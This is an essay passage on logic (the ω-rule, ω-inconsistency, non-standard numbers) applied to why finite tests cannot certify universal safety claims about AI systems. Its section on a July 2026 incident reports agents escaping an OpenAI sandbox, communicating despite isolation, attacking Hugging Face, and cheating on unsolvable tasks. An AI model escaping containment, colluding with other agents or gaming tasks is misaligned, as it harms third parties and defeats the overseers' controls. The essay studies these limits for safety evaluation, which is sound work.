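# Why finite safety tests cannot certify universal safety claims: the ω-rule and ω-inconsistency applied to learned systems

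## Instances, universal claims and the ω-rule

A learned system, such as a chat assistant, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. A safety certificate for such a system is a written assurance that it will not behave in some specified harmful way. This assurance is often a universal claim, meaning a claim about every input the system could receive, but the evidence for it usually comes from tests, which cover a finite number of inputs.

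Logicians have studied the same gap since around 1930, in theories about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The Greek letter ω (omega) stands for the sequence of these numbers. A theory is ω-incomplete if it proves a statement about each number separately but doesn't prove it about all numbers at once. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves every separate case and also proves that some case fails, which can happen even when the theory is free of contradiction. The ω-rule is the rule of inference that would close the gap.

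Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts on a chat assistant, sees no stored password revealed, and wants to certify that the assistant never reveals one. Each test settles one instance, which is the claim for a single input, such as "the assistant is safe on input 17". The certificate makes the claim for all inputs. There are 10^200 possible prompts of exactly 100 characters on a keyboard with 100 symbols, so another 10,000 tests would change very little. To derive the universal claim from finitely many test results, the developer needs a bridging premise, a statement that ties the untested prompts to the tested ones. One example is "every untested prompt gets the same treatment as one of the tested ones". No test result is itself a bridging premise, because each covers only one input.

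To bring arithmetic to bear on this, number the inputs. A prompt is a finite string of characters, so one can list all prompts by length, and alphabetically within each length, and let input n be the prompt at place n. If the assistant picks its words partly at random, the random seed counts as part of the input. S(n) then abbreviates "the assistant is safe on input n", and the universal claim is "for all x, S(x)". (Real assistants have a maximum prompt length, so strictly speaking the list stops somewhere. With 10^200 entries or more, the end of the list is no use to a tester, and the logic is easier to follow on a list without one.)

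### Peano arithmetic

Logicians worked most of this out in Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has a name for zero, a sign for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication. It can therefore name every number, with 1 as the next number after 0, 2 as the next number after 1, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as a few elementary axioms about these signs together with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express, which is an important restriction.

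A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic, so a computer can check it mechanically. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For PA, this is equivalent to having no proof of 0 = 1, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether or not any theory proves it.

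A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as a small example from arithmetic shows. The axioms for addition state that x + 0 = x and that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Neither axiom directly states that 0 + x = x, but together they prove that 0 + 0 = 0, then that 0 + 1 = 1, and so on for each number. Without induction, the elementary axioms prove each of these sums but not the general statement that 0 + x = x for all x. With induction, the general proof takes a few lines. The statement holds for 0, and if it holds for x then it holds for x + 1, so it holds for every number. The step from x to x + 1 is proved for an arbitrary x, and checking individual sums, however many, would not establish it.

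### The ω-rule

The ω-rule lets us infer "for all x, S(x)" from the premises S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, one for every number, without any such step from x to x + 1.

As far as truth goes the rule is hard to fault. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, and S holds of each, then S holds of all. The difficulty is that the rule has infinitely many premises. Someone who has established S(0) up to S(9,999) has not applied the rule a little; the premises from S(10,000) onward are missing, and the rule yields nothing until the last of them is in place. There is no last one. Nor could anybody audit a proof that used the rule, since, as Marschall (2021), in *Carnap and Beth on the Limits of Tolerance*, points out, no mechanical procedure decides whether a given application is correct. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* the price of the rule is that deductions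 turn into infinite trees. Logicians study those trees as mathematical objects, but nobody writes one out in full. Theories that contain the rule even have a name of their own, "semi-formal", which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Infinite induction* records. (A restricted form, in which a computer program generates the proofs of all the premises, is within a finite reasoner's reach.)

ω-consistency and the ω-rule have different origins. Kurt Gödel introduced ω-consistency in 1931 in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, where he proved the first incompleteness theorem, which says that a theory of the kind he considered leaves some sentence of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted. His undecided sentence has the form "for all x, r(x)" and amounts to a statement of its own unprovability. He showed that if the theory is consistent, it proves r(0),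 r(1), r(2) and every other instance, but not the sentence itself. To show that the theory does not refute the sentence either, he needed to assume ω-consistency, which excludes theories that prove every instance of such a sentence and also prove that some instance fails. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that can be shown undecided assuming only consistency.

According to *A Note on Restriction Rules* (Saveliev, 2023), David Hilbert was the first to publish the ω-rule, in *Die Grundlegung der elementaren Zahlenlehre* (1931). Alfred Tarski had the idea earlier. In a footnote to *On undecidable statements in enlarged systems of logic* (1939), he dates his first remarks on the rule to 1926 and a lecture about it to a 1927 congress in Warsaw. Rudolf Carnap then discussed it in *The Logical Syntax of Language*, and Rosser named it "Carnap's rule". The name has since misled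 people. For example, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Carnap rule* credits Carnap with introducing the rule.

These logicians disagreed about whether the ω-rule counted as a rule at all. Tarski thought it hard to reconcile with the accepted idea of deduction. Gödel held that rules must operate on finite combinations of symbols, and that this "should be beyond dispute". Carnap called Hilbert's use of the rule "highly questionable" in a 1931 diary entry, but by the time of his book he saw no obstacle to applying it in practice. Marschall, who reports all three positions, thinks Carnap was wrong, for a reason that depends on the non-standard numbers described below.

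The ω-rule is attractive because adding it to PA gives a theory that proves every true sentence of arithmetic and no false one. Saveliev gives a short proof that works up from simple sentences to complicated ones. PA settles equations between named numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, by calculation. For a sentence "for all x, F(x)", suppose the enlarged theory has already proved or refuted each of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. If it proves all of them, the ω-rule gives the universal sentence. If it refutes at least one, say F(k), it also refutes the universal sentence. Sentences built with "not" and "and" are easier to handle. The enlarged theory therefore settles every sentence, and does so correctly, because neither the axioms nor the rule leads from true sentences to a false one. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem, which concerns theories whose proofs a machine can check, because nobody can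 check proofs that use the ω-rule.

### Leaving the claim open and proving it false

Without the ω-rule, a theory can prove every instance of a universal claim without proving the claim itself, and this can happen in two quite different ways.

A theory is ω-incomplete if, for some property S, it proves S(0), S(1), S(2) and every further instance but does not prove "for all x, S(x)". The addition axioms without induction are ω-incomplete, as the example of 0 + x shows. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some S, it proves every instance of S(x) and also proves "for some x, not S(x)". A theory is ω-consistent if there is no such S.

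Two hypothetical auditors of the password assistant agree that it is safe on any particular prompt they are given, so questions about single prompts cannot distinguish them. They differ on whether it is safe on all prompts. The first says that this doesn't follow from anything she has accepted, and she leaves the question open. The second says that some prompt causes a leak, though he cannot say which. The first auditor's position is ω-incomplete and the second's is ω-inconsistent.

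The second auditor need not ever contradict himself. Any proof of a contradiction from what he accepts would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the prompts he has cleared. However long that list is, it is consistent to believe that every prompt on it is safe and that some other prompt leaks.

The two conditions are closely related all the same. If a theory does not prove "for all x, S(x)", then adding the negation of that sentence as a new axiom creates no contradiction. Hence any ω-incomplete theory turns into a consistent ω-inconsistent one with the addition of a single axiom. (A consistent theory that is ω-inconsistent is also ω-incomplete by the letter of the definition, since it has every instance and lacks the universal claim. The reverse does not hold, so it is worth asking of any ω-incomplete theory whether it merely leaves the claim open.)

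### A worked example: PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

The standard example applies this recipe to PA's own consistency, using Gödel's method of treating proofs as numbers. Gödel gave each sign of his formal language a number, such as 1 for "zero" and 3 for "the next number after". He then turned a string of signs into a single number by using the signs' numbers as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. For example, the string for the number 1 is "the next number after" followed by "zero", which becomes 2^3 × 3^1 = 24. Since a number splits into primes in only one way, the number determines the string. A proof is a finite series of such strings and gets a number by the same method.

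Now let S(n) mean "n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1". For any given n, we can check this by factoring n and seeing whether the exponents encode a list of formulas, whether each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, and whether the last is 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, no n meets all these conditions, so every S(n) is true. PA can also prove the result of any such finite calculation, so it proves S(0), S(1), S(2) and every other instance.

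The universal claim "for all x, S(x)" means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. PA therefore proves every instance of S(x) but not the universal claim, so it is ω-incomplete.

The theorem limits only what PA itself can prove, so one can still argue for PA's consistency from outside PA. One argument is that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, which they could not do if the axioms led to a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen gave an argument that assumes less in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used only elementary reasoning and a form of induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers, which PA cannot prove. Both arguments derive the universal claim from an additional premise and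 make no use of checked instances.

Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", that is, "for some x, not S(x)". T is consistent, assuming, as always here, that PA is. If T led to a contradiction, PA by itself would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. But T is ω-inconsistent, because it proves every instance S(n), since it contains all of PA, and also proves that S(n) fails for some n, since that is its new axiom.

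T proves that some number fails, but for each particular number it also proves that this number does not fail. T's extra axiom is false of the ordinary numbers, but T is consistent, so searching it for a contradiction will never reveal this. Gödel built an ω-inconsistent theory in this way in 1931, by adding the negation of his undecided sentence to a consistent system.

A theory can be ω-inconsistent without using self-reference. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, gives the example of a theory that denies induction for some property: 0 has the property, x + 1 has it whenever x does, and yet not every number has it. The theory proves that 0 has the property, then that 1 does, and so on for each number, but it also proves that some number lacks it. For a sufficiently complicated property, this denial is consistent with weak systems of arithmetic, though not with PA, which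 includes the induction axiom being denied.

Salehi also places ω-consistency between consistency and soundness, the requirement that everything a theory proves about the numbers be true. T is consistent but not ω-consistent, and Georg Kreisel showed in the 1950s that an ω-consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The logician Craig Smoryński called the notion "pointless", and he has a case as far as the first incompleteness theorem goes, since Rosser showed that the theorem holds without assuming it. But T is consistent, so we still need a term for what is badly wrong with it.

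### Non-standard numbers

By a basic theorem of logic, every consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects in which all the theory's axioms hold. T is consistent, so it has a model, and in that model some object e fails S. The object e cannot be 0, because T proves S(0), and it cannot be 1, 2 or any other number reachable by counting, for the same reason. So the model contains the ordinary numbers and at least one other object that counts as a number under the axioms. Logicians call these extra objects non-standard numbers.

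PA proves that the only numbers up to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and likewise for every other ordinary number, so the non-standard number e must be larger than all of them. PA also proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor. So e − 1, e − 2 and so on exist and are also non-standard, and counting down from e never reaches 0. Within the model, e fits the description "encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1", but what it encodes is not a finite list of finite formulas, so nobody could print it and check it.

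PA's axioms allow non-standard numbers because PA has induction only for properties that its language can express, and "ordinary" is not one of them. If it were, induction would prove that every number is ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and x + 1 is ordinary whenever x is. Adding more true axioms of the same type does not help. We can take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, then add a new name c with the axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some large enough ordinary number satisfies those, so no contradiction can arise. The resulting theory therefore has a model, and in every model c names a non-standard number. If c is read as "the prompt that leaks", this is the second auditor's position.

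The ω-rule depends on the assumption that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are. In a model of T, every premise S(n) is true and the conclusion is false. Marschall defends an objection to Carnap that the Dutch logician E. W. Beth based on this fact. Beth imagined a second logician, Carnap*, whose intuitions about numbers match a model like T's. Both men read the same instruction to go through all the numerals. Carnap goes through the ordinary ones, finds that S holds of each, and concludes that PA is consistent. Carnap* counts additional things as numerals, finds that S fails for one of them, and rejects the conclusion. The wording of the rule does not settle who has understood "and so on" correctly. Carnap replied that the story works only if Carnap* also interprets the language of the discussion in a deviant way. That is true, but on Marschall's reading it supports Beth's point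 that people who share the rule must already share an understanding of which cases the list contains, and that the rule cannot give them this understanding.

Every prompt that reaches the password assistant is a finite string of characters and corresponds to an ordinary natural number. If "for all x, S(x)" is false of the assistant, then some text that a person could type makes it reveal a password. The server never receives non-standard prompts. They are needed only to explain how a person or a theory can claim, without contradiction, that the assistant is safe on each prompt anyone can name and yet unsafe on some prompt.

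## Writing the safety claim down and working out what passed tests show

A certificate's claim is usually an ordinary English sentence, such as "the assistant never reveals a stored password". That sentence is too vague to compare with a test record until someone defines what counts as the assistant, which inputs it may receive, how long a run lasts and what counts as revealing.

### From a sentence to a formula

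In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) combine these decisions into one relation, Viol(P, x, s), which holds when running the program P on the input x for s steps has produced a violation. The safety of P is then the claim "for all x and all s, not Viol(P, x, s)". The step count makes each case checkable, because anyone can run P on x for s steps and look at the output. Without a step limit, checking that P never produces a violation on x could mean watching a run that doesn't end.

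For the password assistant, P includes the trained weights (the numbers learned in training), the software that runs them, the developer's standing instructions and any tools the assistant can call. If the developer changes any of these, that makes a different P, which the old tests did not test. The input x is everything that can vary between runs: the whole conversation, any web page or file the assistant reads, and the random seed. The steps might be the words written so far.

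Viol takes the most thought. A script can check whether the output contains a string from the password list, so "the output contains a listed password" is a usable definition. But an assistant that spells the password backwards doesn't violate it. The developer can widen the definition, say by putting the output through twenty decoding programs first, as long as a finite procedure still gives the verdict. If the verdict comes from another model that grades the output, then Viol means "the grader flags the output", and the certificate is about what the grader flags. (Kang and Kim count a poor definition among the places where risk remains even after a proof.)

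The claim now involves two numbers, x and s, where S(n) had one. The logic is the same, because we can list the pairs (x, s) in order of their sum and let S(n) be the claim that the nth pair shows no violation.

### What one case can prove or refute

Logicians sort claims by the words "every" and "some" at the front. A claim of the form "some x passes this finite check" is a Σ1 claim, and "every x passes this finite check" is a Π1 claim. The letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product, and the 1 means the claim has a single block of such words.

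The safety claim "The assistant never reveals a password" is Π1, and its negation, "The assistant can be made to reveal a password", is Σ1. One leaking prompt, with its transcript, proves the negation and so refutes the safety claim. A long search that finds no such prompt neither refutes the negation nor proves the safety claim, however many clean transcripts it produces.

Another safety claim is that an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, always eventually hands back control to the user. This is a Π2 claim because it has the form "for every request there is a step at which the agent hands back control", with "every" before "there is". A million completed requests don't prove the claim, since the next one may hang, and a request that has been running for nine hours doesn't refute it, since the agent may hand back control in the tenth. For a single request, "the agent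 eventually hands back control on request 17" is a Σ1 claim, which a test can confirm but not refute, so the tester should record a timeout as neither a pass nor a failure.

A deadline changes the claim's logical form. "The agent hands back control within ten minutes of every request" is Π1, so one late case refutes it. The same is true of rules for people. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A single log entry can show a breach of that rule, whereas no log could show a breach of "staff will eventually respond".

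| Claim | Form | Can test results alone prove it? | Can they refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It can be made to reveal a password | Σ1 | Yes, with one leaking prompt | No |
| It never reveals a password | Π1 | No | Yes, with one leaking prompt |
| It always hands back control within ten minutes | Π1 | No | Yes, with one late case |
| It always eventually hands back control | Π2 | No | No |

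Computer scientists make nearly the same distinction between safety and liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, where something bad happens that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every partial run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. One example of liveness in the paper is guaranteed service, which requires that every request for service is eventually met.

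They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which helps when drafting a certificate. "The agent works only on its assigned task until it hands back control" contains the safety claim that the agent does nothing else before handing back control and the liveness claim that it eventually hands it back. A test can catch a breach of the safety claim. It is better to list the two claims separately, so that nobody reads a clean test record as support for both.

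Alpern and Schneider's definitions apply to one run at a time, but some claims compare runs. "Never reveals a password" might mean that the assistant's output doesn't depend on the password, so that a user couldn't learn even its first letter. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, analyses a similar requirement, that a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it holds. If programs may publish for ever and the observer ignores timing, this is a Π2 claim, because when one run has published a value and the other hasn't, the observer can only wait. If every reply ends within a fixed number of steps, comparing two replies is a finite check and the claim is Π1 again. The certificate's English sentence can therefore be written as at least two different formulas, which can differ in what a test can refute.

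### One untested input

Suppose the claim is the plain Π1 one and the assistant, P, has passed all 10,000 of the developer's tests. Let F be the set of tested prompts. For any prompt u outside F, we can define a second assistant, P′, that prints the password if its input is u and otherwise does whatever P does.

P′ is unsafe, but it passes every test in F with the same transcripts as P. A rule that issues certificates based on transcripts alone would therefore certify P′ if it certified P. So an evaluator who knows nothing about a system except its test results must withhold the certificate until F contains every input to be sure of never certifying an unsafe system.

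Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the evaluator gets the same answers from P′ as from P and so picks the same prompts. Choosing prompts at random helps very little. With k tests and N possible prompts, the prompts' probabilities of being tested add up to at most k, so at least one prompt has a probability of at most k/N. For 10,000 tests and the 10^200 possible prompts of 100 characters, k/N is one in 10^196.

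The same construction works for the length of the run. Pérez-Acle uses a program that counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. For any number of steps the tester allows, some d puts the violation just beyond that limit. For the claim that every request gets an answer, the corresponding program replies within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs for ever. For any finite set of test inputs, some version of this program has its bad input outside the set.

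No sensible developer would ship P′ on purpose. The construction shows only that an unsafe system could have produced the transcripts, not how likely such a system is. To rule out P′, the developer needs a bridging premise.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated the point with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, in a machine his university had bought. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible share of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. He concluded that testing could be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the terms used here, the claim that a bug exists is Σ1, and the claim that there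 are no bugs is Π1.

Dijkstra's remark follows from an argument about black boxes, mechanisms that the tester knows only from the outside. His remedy was to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

### When the evaluator may read the code

An evaluator who can read P′ will discover the trick by finding the line that compares the input with u. Reading helps less with a learned system, because the readable part of the program is short and the behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers, which need not contain anything as plain as a comparison line. But even a perfect reader with unlimited time and a fully legible program faces a different limit.

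In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run eventually halts. Suppose some program D could. We could then number all programs and write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to find out whether program n halts on input n. G loops forever if D's answer is "halts" and halts otherwise. When G runs on its own number, it does the opposite of D's answer, so D is wrong about that run, contradicting the assumption.

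Deciding whether a program is safe is at least as hard as deciding whether it halts. Given an unsafe program Q and any program e, we can build a new program that first simulates e internally and, if the simulation ends, then behaves like Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when e halts, so a checker that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would also solve the halting problem. Kang and Kim, who give this argument, assume that at least one unsafe program exists and that simulating e first neither causes a violation nor prevents the later one.

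Kang and Kim also prove that a better source of test cases does not solve this problem. In their set-up, a proposer computes a sequence of candidate attacks on a given program, and a stopping rule fixes how many to try. A checker runs each candidate, and the procedure reports either "violation found" or "no violation found". Reports of a violation are always correct, but for every proposer and stopping rule, the procedure reports "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. Developers already use AI models to attack other models, and the result would apply even to a model trained on every known exploit.

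If the procedure missed only finitely many unsafe programs, someone could list those programs in a table and check the table first. The result would be a procedure that always finishes and is always right, which Turing's theorem rules out. The argument assumes only that the proposer is a computer program that always produces a next candidate, so it covers a proposer that goes through all inputs in order as well as any trained attack model, however good.

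Infinitely many missed programs may still be a tiny share of an infinite collection, and they might all be programs that nobody would write. Kang and Kim accept that a better proposer finds more of the existing violations within a given budget. But their theorem means that however good the attackers are, their finding no violations does not in general imply that there are none. If it does for a particular system, the reason has to come from facts about that system.

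### Which claims evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle works out the limits for each form of claim. The setting is an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for as long as it likes, but must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A category of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program in the category and never does so for a program outside it. The main theorem gives these results:

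| Requirement | Form | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | Π1 | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same values whichever secret it holds | Π2 | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | Π2 | No | No |
| Any of the three within a time limit of T steps | Finite check | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

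Each "no" follows from the fact that no procedure can confirm every case of non-halting. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. If another procedure confirmed every case of non-halting, running the two side by side would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For the response requirement, given any program M, we can build another that, on request n, simulates M for n steps, answers if M is still running, and loops forever if M has halted. The new program answers every request exactly when M never halts, so confirming compliance would confirm non-halting. For violations, we can build a program that ignores n, simulates M until it halts, and only then answers. This program leaves requests unanswered exactly when M never halts, so confirming violations would also confirm non-halting.

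A "no" under compliance means that no single procedure confirms all the compliant programs. Any checker that never certifies an unsafe program must leave some safe ones uncertified, and Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a safe program, q, for a given checker. q searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would be unsafe and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. So no such certificate exists, and q searches forever without ever performing the forbidden operation. This makes q safe, but the checker can't certify it. q consists of the checker plus some extra code, whose length hardly depends on the checker. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was between 938 and 949 characters long.

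Evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour exactly when some finite record of that behaviour, drawn from a list a machine can generate, is enough to establish it. For example, a finite record can confirm that a program calls the audit routine on input 0, because nothing later can undo the call, but it cannot confirm that the program does so on every input. A certificate should use confirmable claims where it can, though many of the claims people want from a safety certificate say that something never happens, and finite records generally cannot confirm those.

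In the last row of the table, only the first T steps count, so the gatekeeper can get the answer by running the program for T steps. It can't get the right answer every time with much less work. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any answer that arrives well inside the time limit is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use roughly the whole limit on this program. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the full run was right every time, and the other seven, including one that simulated half the run, were wrong at every limit. A pre-check that is always faster than a trial run must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

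### How often random programs cause trouble

These programs are all built to defeat a checker. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a very simple computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle then compared their actual behaviour with the result of a test that stops after a fixed number of steps.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost at once. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

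That is fair for these programs, but it applies only partly to a chat assistant. The safety test ran each program on a single input, so the figures concern how long to watch a run, not untested prompts, which are the main worry with an assistant. The error counts also leave out programs whose true behaviour the analysis couldn't settle, and a late violation is more likely among those than among programs that halt or visibly repeat themselves. Some people also deliberately search for prompts that make a deployed assistant behave unsafely.

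Beyond 64 steps, lengthening the confidentiality test no longer helped. It kept rejecting between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it produced 5,434 of these false alarms. In every case, the program published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other at any cut-off. These false alarms result from the claim's Π2 form, and an even longer test would have produced them too.

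### What undecidability leaves open for a single system

The theorem is that no single procedure sorts all programs correctly. It does not follow that there is a program whose safety no one can establish, and Kang and Kim rightly call it a misreading to conclude from results like these that nobody can ever certify any system as safe. For example, a program is safe if its text contains no instruction for the forbidden operation and no way of creating one, and a reader can verify this in a minute.

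Many small programs are nearly as easy. Pérez-Acle also ran every valid program of one to four instructions over two registers, 483,641 in all. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of them as safe, without error. These programs are far simpler than a language model, so the figure doesn't predict how often learned systems could be certified. It does show that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solvable in many cases.

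Some individual programs are still hard to verify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program is short and easy to read, and it passed tests of up to a million steps. A companion program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. An evaluator who reads the Goldbach program can see exactly what would have to be proved, which the test results don't show, but would still need a proof.

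A program can also be safe without being provably safe in a given theory. For example, suppose a program checks each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints the password if one encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. This program is safe if and only if PA is consistent, so PA proves every instance of its safety but not the universal claim. Someone who accepts one of the arguments from outside PA for its consistency can still certify the program.

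(Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The number of possible states is so large that this is little comfort to a tester.)

### The sandbox escape of July 2026

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a developer runs a system so that its actions can't reach anything outside. "No agent in this sandbox gets out" is a Π1 claim in which P is the sandbox and x is whatever the agents inside it do. OpenAI relied on such a claim in July 2026, when it ran internal tests, with safeguards reduced, of how well several models could attack computer systems. Agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes that "we had tested and validated this sandbox" and that the agents combined previously unknown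 vulnerabilities.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because their data didn't capture all of the activity.

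Kang and Kim treat the escape as a textbook case in which the tests had settled finitely many instances and the agents produced one that the tests had not covered. The escape also illustrates why the reassuring figures for random programs don't transfer. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and many of those given unsolvable tasks looked for a way to cheat. Their search produced a very different sample of inputs from a random one.

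The logical gap was only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen instances of disallowed internet access as early as late May. One such instance is enough to refute a Π1 claim, but the company had not yet understood what these instances meant for containment. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team blocked an access route it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access.

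## How a system can pass every test and still hold an ω-inconsistent view

OpenAI's tests missed an ordinary fault in the sandbox that failed in July 2026. A different problem can arise when people ask an AI system to judge a safety claim, for instance by having a model review a program or describe how it would behave. The system can answer every question about a single case correctly and still give a wrong answer about all the cases together.

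Suppose three versions of the password assistant have passed the same 10,000 tests, and the developer also asks each version about its own safety. Version A leaks the password on input 48,211, which was not among the tests, so testing that input would reveal the fault. Version B is safe on every input and answers correctly about any single input, but when the developer asks whether it is safe on all of them, it replies that it can't tell. Its view is ω-incomplete but contains nothing false. Version C is also safe on every input and would answer correctly about each one, but it asserts that some input makes it leak, so it is the only version with an ω-inconsistent view.

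If every instance is true, the universal claim is also true, because there are no other inputs on which it could fail. So version C has no leak to repair. Its error is in what it asserts about itself, and more tests can't correct that error, since they would only confirm the answers version C already gives about individual inputs.

A system's stance on a question is what it is committed to, which an evaluator can read from its assertions, probabilities or actions. These can disagree, as when a model asserts that it never reveals passwords and then reveals one. Versions B and C act identically and differ only in their assertions.

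### Why questions about single cases do not expose it

Questions about single inputs can't distinguish version B from version C, just as they couldn't distinguish the two auditors of the password assistant, and even an infinite list of them wouldn't help. Version C's answers about single inputs also don't contradict its assertion that some input leaks, so the evaluator won't find a contradiction by comparing them.

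Any finite part of version C's view contains S(n) for only finitely many n, and perhaps also the sentence "for some x, not S(x)". If 9,999 is the largest number it mentions, all its sentences are true in a model where S fails at 10,000 and holds everywhere else, so they can't contradict one another. Such a system could exist, as an assistant like version A with a leak just beyond the tested inputs. An evaluator whose transcript shows a system clearing 10,000 inputs and asserting that some input leaks may therefore be unable to tell whether the system's view is ω-inconsistent or whether it is right about a leak.

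The compactness theorem states that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of the set has one, so version C's complete view has a model. In such a model, the failing input is a non-standard number, as it was for the second auditor.

(This construction treats S as a label whose application the axioms leave open. If S means "n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1", arithmetic already settles each instance, and nobody is free to let S fail at 10,000. The finite parts still have models, because the whole theory does, but in any model that obeys the axioms the failing number is non-standard.)

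### Questions that can expose it

When asked whether it is safe on every input, version B replies that it can't tell and version C replies that it isn't. Their answers distinguish the two versions but don't yet show that anything is wrong with version C, because an assistant that really had a leak and understood its own workings accurately would give the same reply.

The evaluator can then ask the system for an input that leaks the password, and run it. If the password appears, the system was right and the evaluator has found a fault; otherwise, the system was wrong about that one input. A consistent theory that is ω-inconsistent about S never proves that a particular input fails, since it proves S(n) for every n. But a system that can't name a failing input isn't necessarily ω-inconsistent, because it's possible to know that an error exists without knowing where it is. A checksum, for example,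 can show that a file has changed without showing which character changed.

An evaluator learns more by asking for a bound on the failing input. A failed checksum at least confines the error to a file of known length, but a consistent theory that proves every instance of S cannot prove any numerical bound on the failing case. Suppose it proved that some input below 1,000,000 fails. It also proves S(0), S(1) and so on up to S(999,999), and basic arithmetic proves that there are no other numbers below 1,000,000, so it would contradict itself. The same argument applies to any other bound. The evaluator should insist on a bound written in digits, because a theory can always define e as the smallest failing number and prove that the failure lies below e + 1, which doesn't show how large e is.

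Real assistants have a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If version C accepts this limit and every S(n) but still asserts that some prompt leaks, its view is contradictory in the ordinary sense. But deriving the contradiction prompt by prompt takes a premise for each of the 10^200 or more prompts, which is too many for anyone to write out. For someone who can only ask about single prompts, the view is therefore as hard to refute as an ω-inconsistent one.

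### A dialogue with a software checker

Suppose a company uses a theorem-proving assistant to check programs. The assistant answers questions with formal proofs, and a separate proof checker confirms that each proof follows from the assistant's axioms. By mistake, the axioms are those of T, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

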